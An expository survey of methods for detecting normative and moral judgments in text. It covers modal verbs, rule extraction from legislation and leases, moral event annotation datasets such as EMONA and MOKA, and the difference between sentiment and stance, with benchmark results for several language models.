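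A modal sense classifier learns from labelled sentences to identify the sense of a modal verb. Ana Marasović and Anette Frank built one in 2016 for "can", "could", "may", "must", "shall" and "should". Their neural network labels each sentence deontic (about obligation or permission), epistemic (about what is likely or possible) or dynamic (about ability, as in "she can swim"). One label per sentence is not always enough, because a sentence like "He must be upset, so you should apologise" contains both an inference and moral advice.

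*The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (Pyatkin, Sadde and colleagues, 2021) proposed event-based modality detection to deal with this. The program has to find each word that signals modality (the trigger), its sense, and the event it applies to. In the example, "must" marks being upset as plausible, and "should" marks apologising as something to be done. In a judgment record, the event usually supplies the action. The full scheme has six senses in two groups.

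| Group | Sense | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Rules and norms | He must apologise |
| Priority | Desires and wishes | I'd prefer to meet after lunch |
| Priority | Plans and goals | To catch the ferry, we must leave now |
| Plausibility | State of knowledge | He must be home by now |
| Plausibility | State of the world | Milk can turn sour in a day |
| Plausibility | State of the agent | She can swim to the island |

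Of the modal senses, only the one for rules and norms expresses a normative judgment. Advice to use a smaller screwdriver falls under plans and goals, which is also a priority sense, so separating priority from plausibility is not enough to identify normative judgments.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on about 11,000 news sentences in which experts had marked 8,318 triggers. The triggers took 1,502 forms, including nouns such as "rights" and adjectives such as "necessary". The model reached an F1 of 0.93 when the task was to find the six modal verbs and separate priority from plausibility. Its F1 was 0.69 on all triggers and 0.60 on the sense for rules and norms.

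The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because a simple program that gave every word its most frequent label in the training data scored the same. Most of these verbs must therefore have one usual sense in news. Context did carry some information, since the model still scored 0.78 at separating priority from plausibility when the researchers marked the trigger's position but hid the word. With both the word and the sentence, it scored 0.91.

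Finding the event was harder. The model scored 0.56 on identifying the event's main word, and 0.72 when the researchers supplied the correct trigger. Two experts rechecked 27 expressions that the model seemed to have wrongly flagged as modal, and found that 21 were real modal expressions that the annotators had missed.

### Rules in laws and contracts

Laws and contracts suit these methods better because their drafters state rules openly and reuse a small set of phrases. But "shall" does not always introduce a rule. *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation* (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a common sentence, "It shall apply from 23 November 2016", which tells nobody to do anything. The paper counts a sentence as a rule only if it names who must do what.

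Their definition comes from a scheme that divides a rule into five parts. In "Citizens must separate their recyclables before disposing of trash, or else face a fine", the parts are the people it binds (citizens), the modal verb (must), the action (separating recyclables), the condition (before disposing of trash) and the penalty (a fine). EU laws often spread these parts over several sentences, so the researchers' definition requires only the first three.

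Two specialists in EU policy labelled about 7,200 sentences containing "shall" or "must", and the researchers compared two methods on a fifth of them. The first used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words, to look for a path from the modal verb through the main verb to a noun naming a person or body. The second was a classifier built on Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text.

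| Method | Accuracy | Precision on rules | Recall on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Legal-BERT classifier | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The parser missed rules such as "It shall inform the Council of any difficulties", because "it" does not name anyone. The classifier caught that sentence but also flagged one requiring a data exchange to comply with a technical document. This was an error, because a data exchange is a process and cannot have obligations. Brandsma and colleagues suggest using the parser when it finds a clear subject and the classifier otherwise. Every test sentence contained "shall" or "must", so these figures do not show how many rules a keyword search would miss because they use other words.

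The prompt in *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for feedback on proposed US regulations, asks a model to extract every obligation, permission and prohibition, including requirements that contain no modal verb. The model must both copy the original wording and summarise the action, so a researcher can check the summary against the text. Conditions and exceptions remain difficult to extract. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple patterns often failed on them. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) split an Australian telecommunications code into small units and had language models translate them into a logic in which one rule can override another. They report promising agreement with experts' translations.

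*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) shows that a small model can perform well, but that its performance can easily collapse. Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, reached an F1 of 0.963 at telling rules from other sentences in a Thai university's policies, compared with 0.898 for hand-written keyword patterns. The gap is narrow partly because the test was easy. The model's F1 and its accuracy of 93.8% imply that more than 80% of the test sentences were rules, so a program that called everything a rule would have reached an F1 of about 0.9.

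Mistral 7B correctly labelled 86.9% of 443 university rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. It had the most trouble with permissions, labelling 22 of 75 as obligations. "May" is ambiguous even in official documents, since it can grant permission or express uncertainty, and "may not" usually forbids. A much simpler statistical model that counted words, trained on labelled rules from the same university, did slightly better at 90.3%.

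Kaewsawee and colleagues then tried Mistral 7B on 200 clauses from leases. Its average F1 across the labels fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and its F1 on permissions was only 0.04. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation, as its instructions for the university policies had encouraged. Stronger models would probably do better, but the result is a good reason to retest a method on each new kind of document.

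### The Moralization Corpus

Ordinary argument has no such fixed phrasing, so researchers search it for moral words. The Moralization Corpus, published in December 2025, is the most detailed study of this approach. Becker and colleagues began with 130 German words, such as those for freedom and guilt, and expanded them into a 3,000-entry dictionary by adding words that appear in similar contexts. They used it to collect the corpus's 11,503 passages, each up to about five sentences long, from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and court reports.

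Two annotators first decided whether each passage was a moralization, meaning that it used a moral value to back a demand. They agreed with a kappa of 0.71. Six trained annotators then marked the value, the demand and the protagonists (the people and groups involved) in each moralization. They labelled each value with a moral foundation and recorded whether each protagonist was making the demand, expected to act on it, or likely to gain or lose from it.

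Every passage in the training and development sets contained a word from the dictionary, but only 18% were moralizations. Across the whole corpus, the share varied by genre, from 36% in parliamentary debates to 6% in non-fiction books. These figures exclude normative judgments that make no demand, such as when a writer only calls an act cruel.

In the test set, the share was 45%. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to an extra round of checking, which they did not have time to do for the other sets. Three experts rechecked the test passages that the first annotators had marked as neutral and found 278 more moralizations. These make up about 18% of the test set's 1,584 passages, so without them the share would have been about 27%. The extra check therefore explains about two thirds of the gap between 18% and 45%, and the rest remains unexplained.

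The experts relabelled roughly a quarter of the test passages first marked neutral. If they had relabelled the same share of neutral passages in the training set, the proportion of training passages marked non-neutral would have risen from 18% to about 38%. The kappa of 0.71 does not measure this kind of error, because two annotators can agree while overlooking the same cases.

The number of moralizations found in a corpus also depends on who labels it. Becker and colleagues gave 150 test passages to two student assistants, three experts and five language models, all with the same detailed instructions. The students labelled 23 to 24% of the passages as moralizations, the experts 38% on average, and the models 59%. In the reference labels, the share was 49%. The researchers think that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition, and that people apply the definition more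 widely as they get to know it.

The models, which included GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or are now outdated. Each ran with seven versions of the prompt. Across all runs, they produced 729 false alarms and 85 misses compared with the majority vote of the five people. Many false alarms came from moral words in neutral contexts, such as a history book's account of the world wars. Others were passages that a person could reasonably have labelled either way.

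The misses had a different cause. The model overlooked a demand in 51 of them, and 43 of those demands were implicit. One letter writer in the corpus complains, "It is outrageous how arrogantly our politicians ignore the needs of our children." The writer obviously wants politicians to do more for children but never states this as a demand, so the sentence contains no "must" or "should".

Modal verbs were still a useful clue. Becker and colleagues examined the passages on which at least 80% of the people and 80% of the model runs agreed. Modal verbs appeared in 22 of the 31 moralizations (71%) and 8 of the 36 neutral passages (22%). But these were the clearest cases, and nearly half were moralizations. If the same rates held in a collection where 18% of passages are moralizations, only about 41% of the passages with a modal verb would be moralizations.

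### When word cues are enough

Word cues work well as a first filter when a person or a better model checks the results. Kaewsawee and colleagues used them to cut 1,663 sentences to 461, which they then classified with Mistral 7B. Without this filter, the program failed to finish within two hours. Filtering saves much more work with news archives. The GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634 Million Article Historical Backfile* provides eMFD scores for 634 million articles, which a researcher could use to choose a few thousand to read closely.

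Recall matters more than precision for a filter, because later steps can discard false alarms but cannot recover passages it removed. Researchers should therefore use a broad word list and read a random sample of the rejected passages. If 10 out of 500 rejected passages contain a judgment, the filter is losing about 20,000 passages with judgments for every million it rejects. Researchers cannot make this estimate from the Moralization Corpus, because every passage in it contains a dictionary word.

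Word cues can also be the main method for finding explicit rules, as long as someone has checked how that type of document phrases them. A pattern for leases, for example, should treat "shall be entitled to" as a permission.

Moral words and modal verbs are a poor way to measure judgments in everyday writing, where people often condemn an act just by describing it. "He sat and watched his mother carry all the shopping in" is plainly a criticism, but it contains no modal verb and no word that means "wrong". MFD2.0 would still find a match, because it lists "mother" under care.

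## Extracting the judged action and the people involved

After finding a passage that contains a judgment, researchers still need to identify which action is being judged and who did what to whom. For this they adapt event extraction, which finds the word naming an action or occurrence and then its participants. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Event Extraction in Large Language Model*, list uses such as monitoring financial risk and following the course of an illness. Most of those uses need a record of what happened, but people also judge things that have not happened yet or never will, so the standard methods need some changes.

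### The steps, applied to the port sentence

The port sentence reads: "The minister said the strikers were right to block the port, but most residents called it shameful."

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the trigger word | "block" |
| Attach agent and patient | Agent: the strikers; patient: the port |
| Resolve pronouns | "it" means blocking the port |
| Mark the status | Happened |
| Rewrite as a general action | Blocking a port during a strike |

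The trigger is the word or phrase that most clearly signals an event. It is usually a verb ("attacked") or a noun made from one ("the attack"), but it can also be a phrase ("blew up"). One event can be about another, as in "the announcement of a merger". Likewise, "said" and "called" are triggers in the port sentence, and the minister and the residents were talking about the blockade. A program that kept only the first verb would record the minister's remark as the judged action.

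The agent performs the action, and the patient is the person or thing it affects. The port is the grammatical patient, but moral objections to a blockade usually concern the people it hurts, and the sentence doesn't identify them. The residents may be among them, but they appear only as judges of the blockade, so recording them as its victims would be a guess.

Resolving pronouns is part of coreference resolution, which links all the mentions of one person or event. If fifty newspapers report the minister's remark, these links let a researcher count one judgment instead of fifty. A program compares the wording, participants and timing of two mentions to decide whether they describe the same event. This is harder across documents because different writers choose different words. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a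 system that links events across news articles and gives each one a moral label, so researchers can compare how several outlets treat the same event.

The status step needs the most adaptation. *From Single- to Cross-Document* (Wen, Han et al., 2026) checked the triggers that GPT-5.2 marked in news articles and found six common types of error, three of which involve treating planned, negated or hypothetical events as real. A program that builds a database of what happened should discard such events, but one that extracts judgments has to keep them. "He must apologise" is about an apology that has not taken place. "They were right not to block the port" approves of an omission, and a program that dropped "not" would reverse the judgment. The judgment record should therefore keep the action and state whether it happened, was only proposed, or was deliberately avoided.

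### How general the action should be

The last step removes names and details so that a researcher can group judgments of similar actions. Deciding how much detail to remove is difficult. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 judgments about lying. Of these, 600 concern lying for personal gain, and 90% of them condemn it. The other 400 concern lying to protect a friend, and 25% condemn it. If the researcher groups them all under "lying", 64% of the judgments are negative, which describes neither kind of lie well.

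Very detailed descriptions have the opposite problem of matching too few judgments to show much about what people in general think. "Lying to a landlord to protect a friend who keeps a cat" may appear only once in the corpus. If *n* independent judgments condemn an action at rate *p*, the standard error of that rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When opinion is evenly split, this is 5 percentage points with 100 judgments and 25 points with four.

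*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested an automatic way to choose a middle level. The researchers wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions, with lying to support somebody and lying out of self-interest counted as separate actions. A language model reduced each scenario to its main action, ideally as a verb with its object, and a second program grouped the results by similarity of meaning. The researchers compared these groups with the original six using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match. With the most reliable prompt, three models scored between 0.75 and 0.87.

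Every model did worse with shorter descriptions. When asked for one word, a model reduced "a doctor performs euthanasia" to "administer", which could equally describe giving a vaccine. Ordinary text would be harder than this test, because Morlat and colleagues wrote the scenarios around the six actions and in a similar style.

The judgment often depends on more than the action. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% of participants supported the farmer, 18% blamed him and the rest were neutral. The record should therefore include context such as the time and place, but models can add context that is not in the text. The list of features for this scenario includes an armed attacker, although the scenario mentions only a stranger.

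Morlat and colleagues also use the judgments to decide where to divide an action. Their program compares the shares of blame, neutrality and support for each scenario with those of existing groups, and starts a new group if none is close enough. This separates cases that people judge differently, but only about 17 people judged each scenario, so some divisions probably reflect chance. It would also be circular to use groups formed this way as evidence that context changes people's judgments.

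The general description of an action should not contain a verdict. Describing a blockade as "holding the town hostage" condemns it, while "blocking a port" is neutral. Motives need similar care, since describing an act as "lying to protect a friend" accepts the liar's explanation, which a critic might reject. A dataset should keep the original words alongside both a specific and a general description, so that researchers can regroup the judgments later.

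The values identified also depend on how much text is labelled at once. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,865 news articles into single events and story-length episodes, then labelled the values that each participant's conduct upheld or violated. In a sample of 192 articles, the episode labels included on average 46% of the values assigned to the single events within them. Labels for whole articles included 97%, but about a fifth of the article labels did not appear on any single event. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to their labelling procedure, which allowed article labels to combine values from many events.

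### Moral labels for every event in the news

*EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people and programs can tell which events in a news article carry a moral judgment. Five annotators marked the word that named each event in 400 American and international articles, for a total of 45,199 events. They then decided whether the author or a person quoted judged each event morally, and gave 9,613 events (21%) one of ten moral foundation labels. About 72% of these labels were negative.

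Lei and colleagues measured agreement by having all five annotators label the same 25 articles. Mean kappa was 0.79 for finding events but only 0.53 for deciding whether an event was morally judged. When annotators agreed that an event was morally judged, their kappa for choosing among the ten labels was 0.72. As in other datasets, annotators disagreed most about whether there was a moral judgment at all.

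Lei and colleagues then compared a lexicon, two OpenAI models and a classifier they had trained on EMONA. The second and third score columns show F1 averaged over the labels, with rare and common labels weighted equally.

| Method | Is the event morally judged? | Which moral label, if any? | Both steps, starting from plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 0.32 | 0.17 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
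| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Trained classifier | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The lexicon did worse in the first column than a program that called every event morally judged, which would score 0.35. GPT-4 did much better, and its agreement with the annotators on whether an event is morally judged (a kappa of 0.47) was close to their agreement with each other. Scores for naming the label were low partly because some labels have few examples. Loyalty, betrayal, purity and degradation each make up only about 1% of the moral labels.

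Starting from plain text reduced the scores only slightly. This suggests that finding the events was not the main difficulty, although the last column also includes a comparatively easy label to predict, the one for words that name no event.

The trained classifier made some mistakes because it ignored the people involved. In a sentence about protesters who attacked the police, it labelled "attacked" as harm, while the annotators chose subversion because the target was an authority. Lei and colleagues had told the annotators to consider the agent and patient of each event but did not have them record either, so the dataset labels the attack without marking who attacked whom.

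Seventy of the articles already had labels from another project, which had marked the events that somebody expressed an opinion about.

| | Morally judged | Not morally judged |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as opinionated | 604 | 886 |
| Not marked as opinionated | 795 | 4,147 |

Fifty-nine percent of the opinionated events carried no moral judgment. For example, a writer who says that a medical policy hurts the economy criticises its results but does not necessarily call it immoral. More surprisingly, 57% of the morally judged events had not been marked as opinionated. Lei and colleagues conclude that moral judgments can be too implicit for ordinary opinion labels to capture. Their example is Donald Trump's announcement that "the time for empty talk is over", which criticises empty talk without calling it wrong.

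That is probably part of the explanation, but EMONA's labels also cover events that nobody in the text judges. One example in the prompt is a sentence stating that Colorado law prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation. The example labels "prohibits" as fairness and "discrimination" as cheating, although the sentence only describes the law. Given the modest agreement between annotators, some of the 795 events may reflect what they found morally significant rather than what a writer or speaker judged.

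The comparison with GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, asked newer models to list the morally loaded words in 60 of the articles. Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1 reached an F1 of only 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on EMONA. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the models had to pick the words out of the full text. The gap between the smaller model and the newer ones suggests that EMONA's "morally loaded" labels follow conventions that a model can learn from examples but will not guess from a short instruction.

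### Participants the text does not mention

In *MOKA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) recorded the participants that EMONA left out. Their dataset contains 5,494 moral events from 474 American news articles. Each entry has a trigger, one or more agents and patients, the moral foundations involved and a status. The status is "actual" for events that have happened or are happening, "intentional" for plans and "speculative" for events that somebody merely thinks possible.

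A patient does not have to appear in the sentence. In one article, the trigger "invalidated" refers to a decision against the Defense of Marriage Act, a law that had denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. The sentence does not mention same-sex couples, so a reader needs the headline and some background knowledge to identify them as the patient. The annotators labelled the decision with fairness and care because it benefited the couples, although the word "invalidated" could suggest harm.

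The label depends on which patient the annotator chooses. Zhang and colleagues report that a ruling to overturn a case could count as harm to one party and care toward another. Their guidelines required annotators to name at least one patient for every event, even if they had to infer one. In a sentence about the Trump administration missing a deadline to impose sanctions on Russia, the guidelines name Congress as the patient, though the American public would be just as reasonable. For articles that two people annotated separately, agreement was 0.77 on agents, 0.64 on patients and 0.59 on status, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. As with unstated demands, a judgment record should mark inferred patients as inferred.

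Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model, Flan-T5, to extract these events automatically and gave it access to two collections of moral examples. The first covers 891 words from the MFD and MFD2.0. For each word, they collected example sentences from dictionaries and averaged the model's internal representations of the word across those sentences. When an article contains one of these words, the model compares it with the stored entries and adds the most relevant information to its own representation.

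The second collection contains short scenarios with moral labels, such as "enjoying your life with your family", labelled "morally good". The program finds the three scenarios closest in meaning to the news passage and adds them to the model's input. This gives the model examples of moral reasoning, but it may also introduce the opinions of the people who labelled the scenarios. If an author defends something these people condemned, the examples could push the model toward the wrong label.

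The table compares MOKA with the same language model without the two collections, and with a 2023 version of ChatGPT given a few worked examples. The figures for agents and patients are shares of exact matches, and the others are F1 scores.

| Model | Trigger | Agent | Patient | Moral label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Flan-T5, trained on the dataset | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
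| MOKA, best result | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The collections helped most with predicting the moral label and hardly at all with identifying the patient. Even these small gains are slightly overstated, because the best results in different columns come from different versions of MOKA. Patients were the hardest part for every model, probably because so many are not mentioned.

MOKA also found the triggers of actual events better than those of speculative ones (0.50 against 0.42), but it labelled the morality of speculative events slightly better (0.60 against 0.57). Zhang and colleagues explain that people who speculate about what others might do often use openly moral language.

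### Results with newer models

Models from late 2025 are much better at the basic steps. Wen and colleagues gave 12 models 330 test items from Chinese news, each with a sentence and three to six candidate words, including deliberately misleading ones such as planned or negated events. Claude Opus 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.86 at choosing the real triggers, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 0.84, and Gemini 3 Pro only 0.72. All three were at least 95% accurate at deciding whether two mentions in the same article described the same event, and at least 91% accurate across articles. However, choosing from a list is easier than finding events in plain text, and the test did not cover agents and patients.

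Moral interpretation remains harder. Wang and colleagues told each model which event and participant to consider, and asked which of 54 values the participant's conduct upheld or violated. GPT-5.2 scored 0.44, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, improved from 0.13 to 0.55 after training on the dataset.

That does not show that the small model understands values better. Language models settled 91% of the labels without a human decision, and when people checked a sample, they judged about 84% of the value labels correct. Training may have taught Llama to imitate the models that made the labels, while the larger models lost points for some reasonable answers. Better models have also come out since these tests.

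The scoring method can make extraction look worse than it is. In the Moralization Corpus, Becker and colleagues scored models on whether they marked exactly the same words as the annotators for each person or group involved. F1 was only 0.20 to 0.28, with GPT-5 mini scoring highest. Giving credit for partial overlap added at most 0.05, so the models were also marking people whom the annotators had left out. When two annotators rated how accurately the models had stated the demand in a passage, the average was 4.27 out of 5. For a judgment record, an accurate statement of the action is usually more useful than an exact match with the words the annotators marked, but someone has to read the output to check its accuracy.

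### Which moral events news outlets report

Recording agents and patients lets researchers study bias in articles that contain little openly moral language. An outlet can influence its readers by choosing which harms to report, even if it describes each one neutrally. Zhang and colleagues could examine this because their dataset includes three articles on each story, from outlets with different political leanings. An expert classified 197 people and organisations as left or right, which gave 1,253 events with a known political direction.

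Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each reported relatively more events in which the other side harmed their own. But outlets of every leaning reported more harm by the right to the left than the reverse. Centrist outlets used the least moral language but focused on events in which someone on the right was the agent.

The differences between outlets are good evidence of selective reporting, since the outlets were covering the same stories. The imbalance they share is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect who held power and which stories the researchers chose. The articles date from 2012 to 2022, and Donald Trump appears in more of them than anyone else. Separating these explanations from bias would require an independent list of what happened.

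The label "subversion" covered opposite judgments, as "care" did in arguments about abortion. Right-leaning outlets wrote disapprovingly of the left subverting the right but approvingly of the right subverting the left.

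## Deciding whether the action is approved, and by whom

Once researchers have extracted an action, they need to record whether anyone approves or disapproves of it, and who. A text's tone can differ from its position, since people can describe an act they accept in grim terms, or write cheerfully about one they know to be wrong. Even so, social scientists widely use sentiment analysis to identify a text's position, as Burnham (2023) notes in *Stance Detection*.

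### What a sentiment score measures

A sentiment tool labels text as positive, negative or neutral, or gives it a score between two extremes. It can do this for a whole document, for each sentence, or for a chosen target. Here is an invented passage:

"The surgeon sawed through my breastbone, and I woke up in agony. I'm so grateful to her."

A document-level tool gives the passage one label, which may depend on whether "agony" outweighs "grateful". At sentence level, the first sentence is negative and the second positive. A target-level tool should find a positive feeling toward the surgeon and a negative one toward the pain. None of these labels directly shows whether the patient thinks the operation was right, although the gratitude is a good clue.

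The opposite happens when a swindler writes, "We sold the same flat to three buyers and laughed all the way to the airport." The sentence expresses delight, but the swindler may know that the fraud was wrong.

A text can also express a clear position with hardly any feeling. Burnham's example is "I'm voting for Joe Biden", which could come from an enthusiast or from someone who considers Biden the least bad option. "You have to give the wallet back" expresses an obligation without using a positive or negative word.

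For long documents, Burnham recommends classifying single sentences. In an earlier comparison, single sentences contained less irrelevant text than segments of about five sentences, and accuracy was similar. But a sentence such as "It was shameful" doesn't name the action, so a program often needs some of the surrounding text to interpret a judgment. It can use the neighbouring sentences as context while still labelling one sentence at a time.

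### Inferring attitudes from verbs

Verbs can reveal an attitude even when a sentence contains no openly emotional words. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) gives the example "x violated y". A writer who chooses "violated" probably blames x, sympathises with y, and assumes that y is valuable, was harmed and is upset about it. A connotation frame records these implications as nine labels, each positive, negative or neutral. Three cover the writer's attitude to the agent (x), the writer's attitude to the patient (y), and the attitude of agent and patient to each other. The other six cover the effect on each of them, their value and their state of mind.

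Crowd workers labelled the 1,000 most common verbs from a set of frequent verbs in the *New York Times*, with 15 answers per verb. Agreement was low (average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25), but the workers rarely gave opposite answers. Rashkin and colleagues then trained a model to predict the labels of new verbs from the contexts in which each verb usually appears. It reached 68% accuracy and an F1 of 0.54, compared with 64% and 0.47 for a program that copied the labels of the three most similar verbs.

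Only 8% of the verbs implied a negative attitude toward the agent, so a search for such verbs would miss most condemnation. The frames also describe verbs out of context. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) partly addresses this with English, Spanish and Russian frames that annotators based on full sentences such as "the firefighter rescued the boy". But a frame still gives only a verb's usual implication. "Block" may suggest that the strikers did something bad, but the minister in the port sentence used it to defend them.

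Deng and Wiebe, in *Sentiment Propagation via Implicature Constraints*, combine two pieces of information: whether an event helps or harms its object, and how the writer feels about that object. Their rules work as follows on "The court freed the innocent man":

1. Freeing somebody is good for that person.
2. "Innocent" suggests that the writer has a positive attitude toward the man.
3. The event helped somebody the writer favours, so the writer probably approves of the event.
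4. The court brought about an event the writer approves of, so the writer probably has a positive attitude toward the court.

If help and a positive attitude count as +1, and harm and a negative attitude count as −1, the writer's attitude to an event is its effect on the person affected multiplied by the writer's attitude to that person. The writer's attitude to the agent has the same sign as their attitude to the event.

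| Sentence | Effect on the man | Attitude to the man | Attitude to the event and the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court freed the innocent man | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The court freed the thug | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The court jailed the innocent man | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The court jailed the thug | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each step can fail. "Innocent" may only report a legal finding, which leaves the writer's attitude to the man unknown. Deng and Wiebe also found that the last step fails when the agent acted by accident or under compulsion. For example, if a higher court had ordered the release, a writer could welcome it and still despise the court that carried it out. A writer may also approve of an event for reasons that aren't moral, so a judgment record should mark the result as inferred.

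Deng and Wiebe tested their rules on editorials and blogs about the Affordable Care Act, in which annotators had marked 1,762 helpful or harmful events. Given one correct attitude, the program inferred the related ones correctly 89% of the time. When it had to detect the starting attitudes itself, the rules raised precision from 57% to 67%, but overall accuracy was only 54%, about the same as calling every attitude positive. The rules were therefore much more reliable than the sentiment tools that supplied their input.

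*An Account of Opinion Implicatures* (2014) describes similar rules that also record who holds each attitude. If a journalist reports a lawyer's remark that the court freed an innocent man, the inferred approval is the lawyer's, and the journalist may not share it.

### Detecting stance toward a judgment

Stance detection takes a text and a target, and returns "for", "against" or "neither":

stance = *f*(text, target)

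The target can be a person, a policy or a statement. Burnham defines stance as how somebody would answer a proposition, and tests it through textual entailment: would a person who read the text infer that the proposition is probably true? Researchers can therefore use stance detection to study norms by making the target a normative judgment. These are reasonable answers for the port sentence, in which the minister said the strikers were right to block the port and most residents called it shameful:

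| Proposition | The minister | Most residents |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the port was wrong | Against | For |
| The strikers were permitted to block the port | For | Neither |
| The strikers had a duty to block the port | Neither | Against |

When a proposition condemns the action, the program must reverse the label before filling in the record. For example, someone who is *for* the proposition "blocking the port was wrong" is *against* the blockade. Using several propositions preserves differences that a single label would hide.

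A target that names only the action, such as "blocking the port", measures support or opposition of any kind. That is too broad for normative judgments, since most opinionated events in EMONA carried no moral judgment. The café owner who wanted to ban scattering ashes on the beach would be against the action, but also against the proposition that it is wrong.

Researchers can detect stance with a fine-tuned classifier, a prompted model or an entailment classifier, which is a language model already trained to classify whether one text implies another. Burnham estimates that a fine-tuned classifier needs at least 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples per topic. An entailment classifier needs none and accepts any proposition, but it has little information about a text's background. In Burnham's tests on stance toward Donald Trump, it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the text didn't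 name him. Human coders also disagreed more often on these texts (34%, compared with 19.5% of those that named Trump).

Training on similar text can make a classifier more accurate. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) compared three methods on 736 hand-labelled messages. A fine-tuned classifier was 72% accurate, 8 to 11 percentage points better than keyword matching and an entailment classifier.

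### How far sentiment and stance diverge

The best-known evidence that sentiment and stance differ comes from about 4,000 tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled for both. The tweets concern atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2021) reports that 60% of the tweets on atheism had positive sentiment and 63% opposed atheism. These shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of the tweets had positive sentiment and opposed atheism. Many were probably warm remarks about God. A researcher who treated positive sentiment as approval would have reported majority support for atheism when most of the tweets opposed it.

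Mohammad and colleagues also tested how well a program could predict stance when given human sentiment labels for every tweet. For each topic, the program used whichever rule worked best, such as counting positive tweets about atheism as "against". The scores below are the average of F1 on "for" and F1 on "against".

| Method | All tweets together | Average of the five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the topic's most common stance | 0.65 | 0.40 |
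| Human sentiment labels | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Classifier using words and short phrases | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Sentiment did worse than guessing in the first column but better in the second, where a method has to recognise both sides of each topic to score well. Sentiment therefore gives some information about stance, but using it to predict stance produces many errors even when the sentiment labels are perfect.

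Aldayel and Magdy measured the association between sentiment and stance across all five topics and found it weak (Cramér's V was 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1). They conclude that the two are independent. That conclusion may be too strong, because positive language can signal opposition on one topic and support on another, and these patterns would partly cancel out when the topics are combined.

Much of the difficulty arises when people express a view of one thing by talking about another. Of the tweets against a target, 27% gave an opinion about something else, compared with 5% of those in favour. The word-based classifier of Mohammad and colleagues scored 0.75 when the opinion was about the target, but only 0.43 when it was about something else, barely above the 0.41 for guessing.

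The mismatch also appears in other collections. For an earlier paper, *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) collected 6,324 replies on four other topics. Thirty percent of the replies about LGBTQ issues had negative sentiment, but only 7% expressed opposition. One reply on immigration thanked Trump for protecting the border, which is positive in sentiment but against immigration.

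The tone of a text may also reflect the writer's role in events. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues analysed 87,617 messages from eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestine Telegram channels. Both groups used the same vocabulary of death and victims, but messages in the pro-Israel channels were mostly written in a neutral, reporting style, while those in the pro-Palestine channels were markedly more negative. A sentiment score would capture this difference in tone but not which killings either group considered justified.

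### Whose judgment it is

A stance label is of little use if it is assigned to the wrong person. The author is the default holder, but quotation, reported speech, irony and role-play complicate this, as these invented examples show.

| Form | Example | Holder | View of the blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "They did the right thing," said the minister. | The minister | For |
| Reported speech | Residents complained that the blockade was shameful. | The residents | Against |
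| Irony | How kind of them to block the only road to the hospital. | The author | Against |
| Role-play | A student playing a striker: "We were right to shut the port." | The character | For |

For quotation and reported speech, a program can find a verb of speaking or thinking, take its subject as the holder, and assign that person the judgment in the clause that follows. It must also resolve pronouns and handle negation, since "she denied that the blockade was wrong" gives her the opposite view. The verb can also reveal the author's opinion. "The minister pointed out that the blockade was wrong" suggests that the author agrees, while "the minister claimed" does not. If the author endorses the view, the program needs to add a second record with the author as holder.

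With irony, it is usually clear who holds the judgment, but the literal words misstate it. Burnham quotes a tweet by Trump: "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!" Burnham treats it as implying that Trump supports global warming, which follows from the wording, but a reader who takes the tweet as a joke about climate warnings would draw a different conclusion about his views. Praise for something that the same text describes as harmful is a useful clue to irony, but many cases depend on knowing the author.

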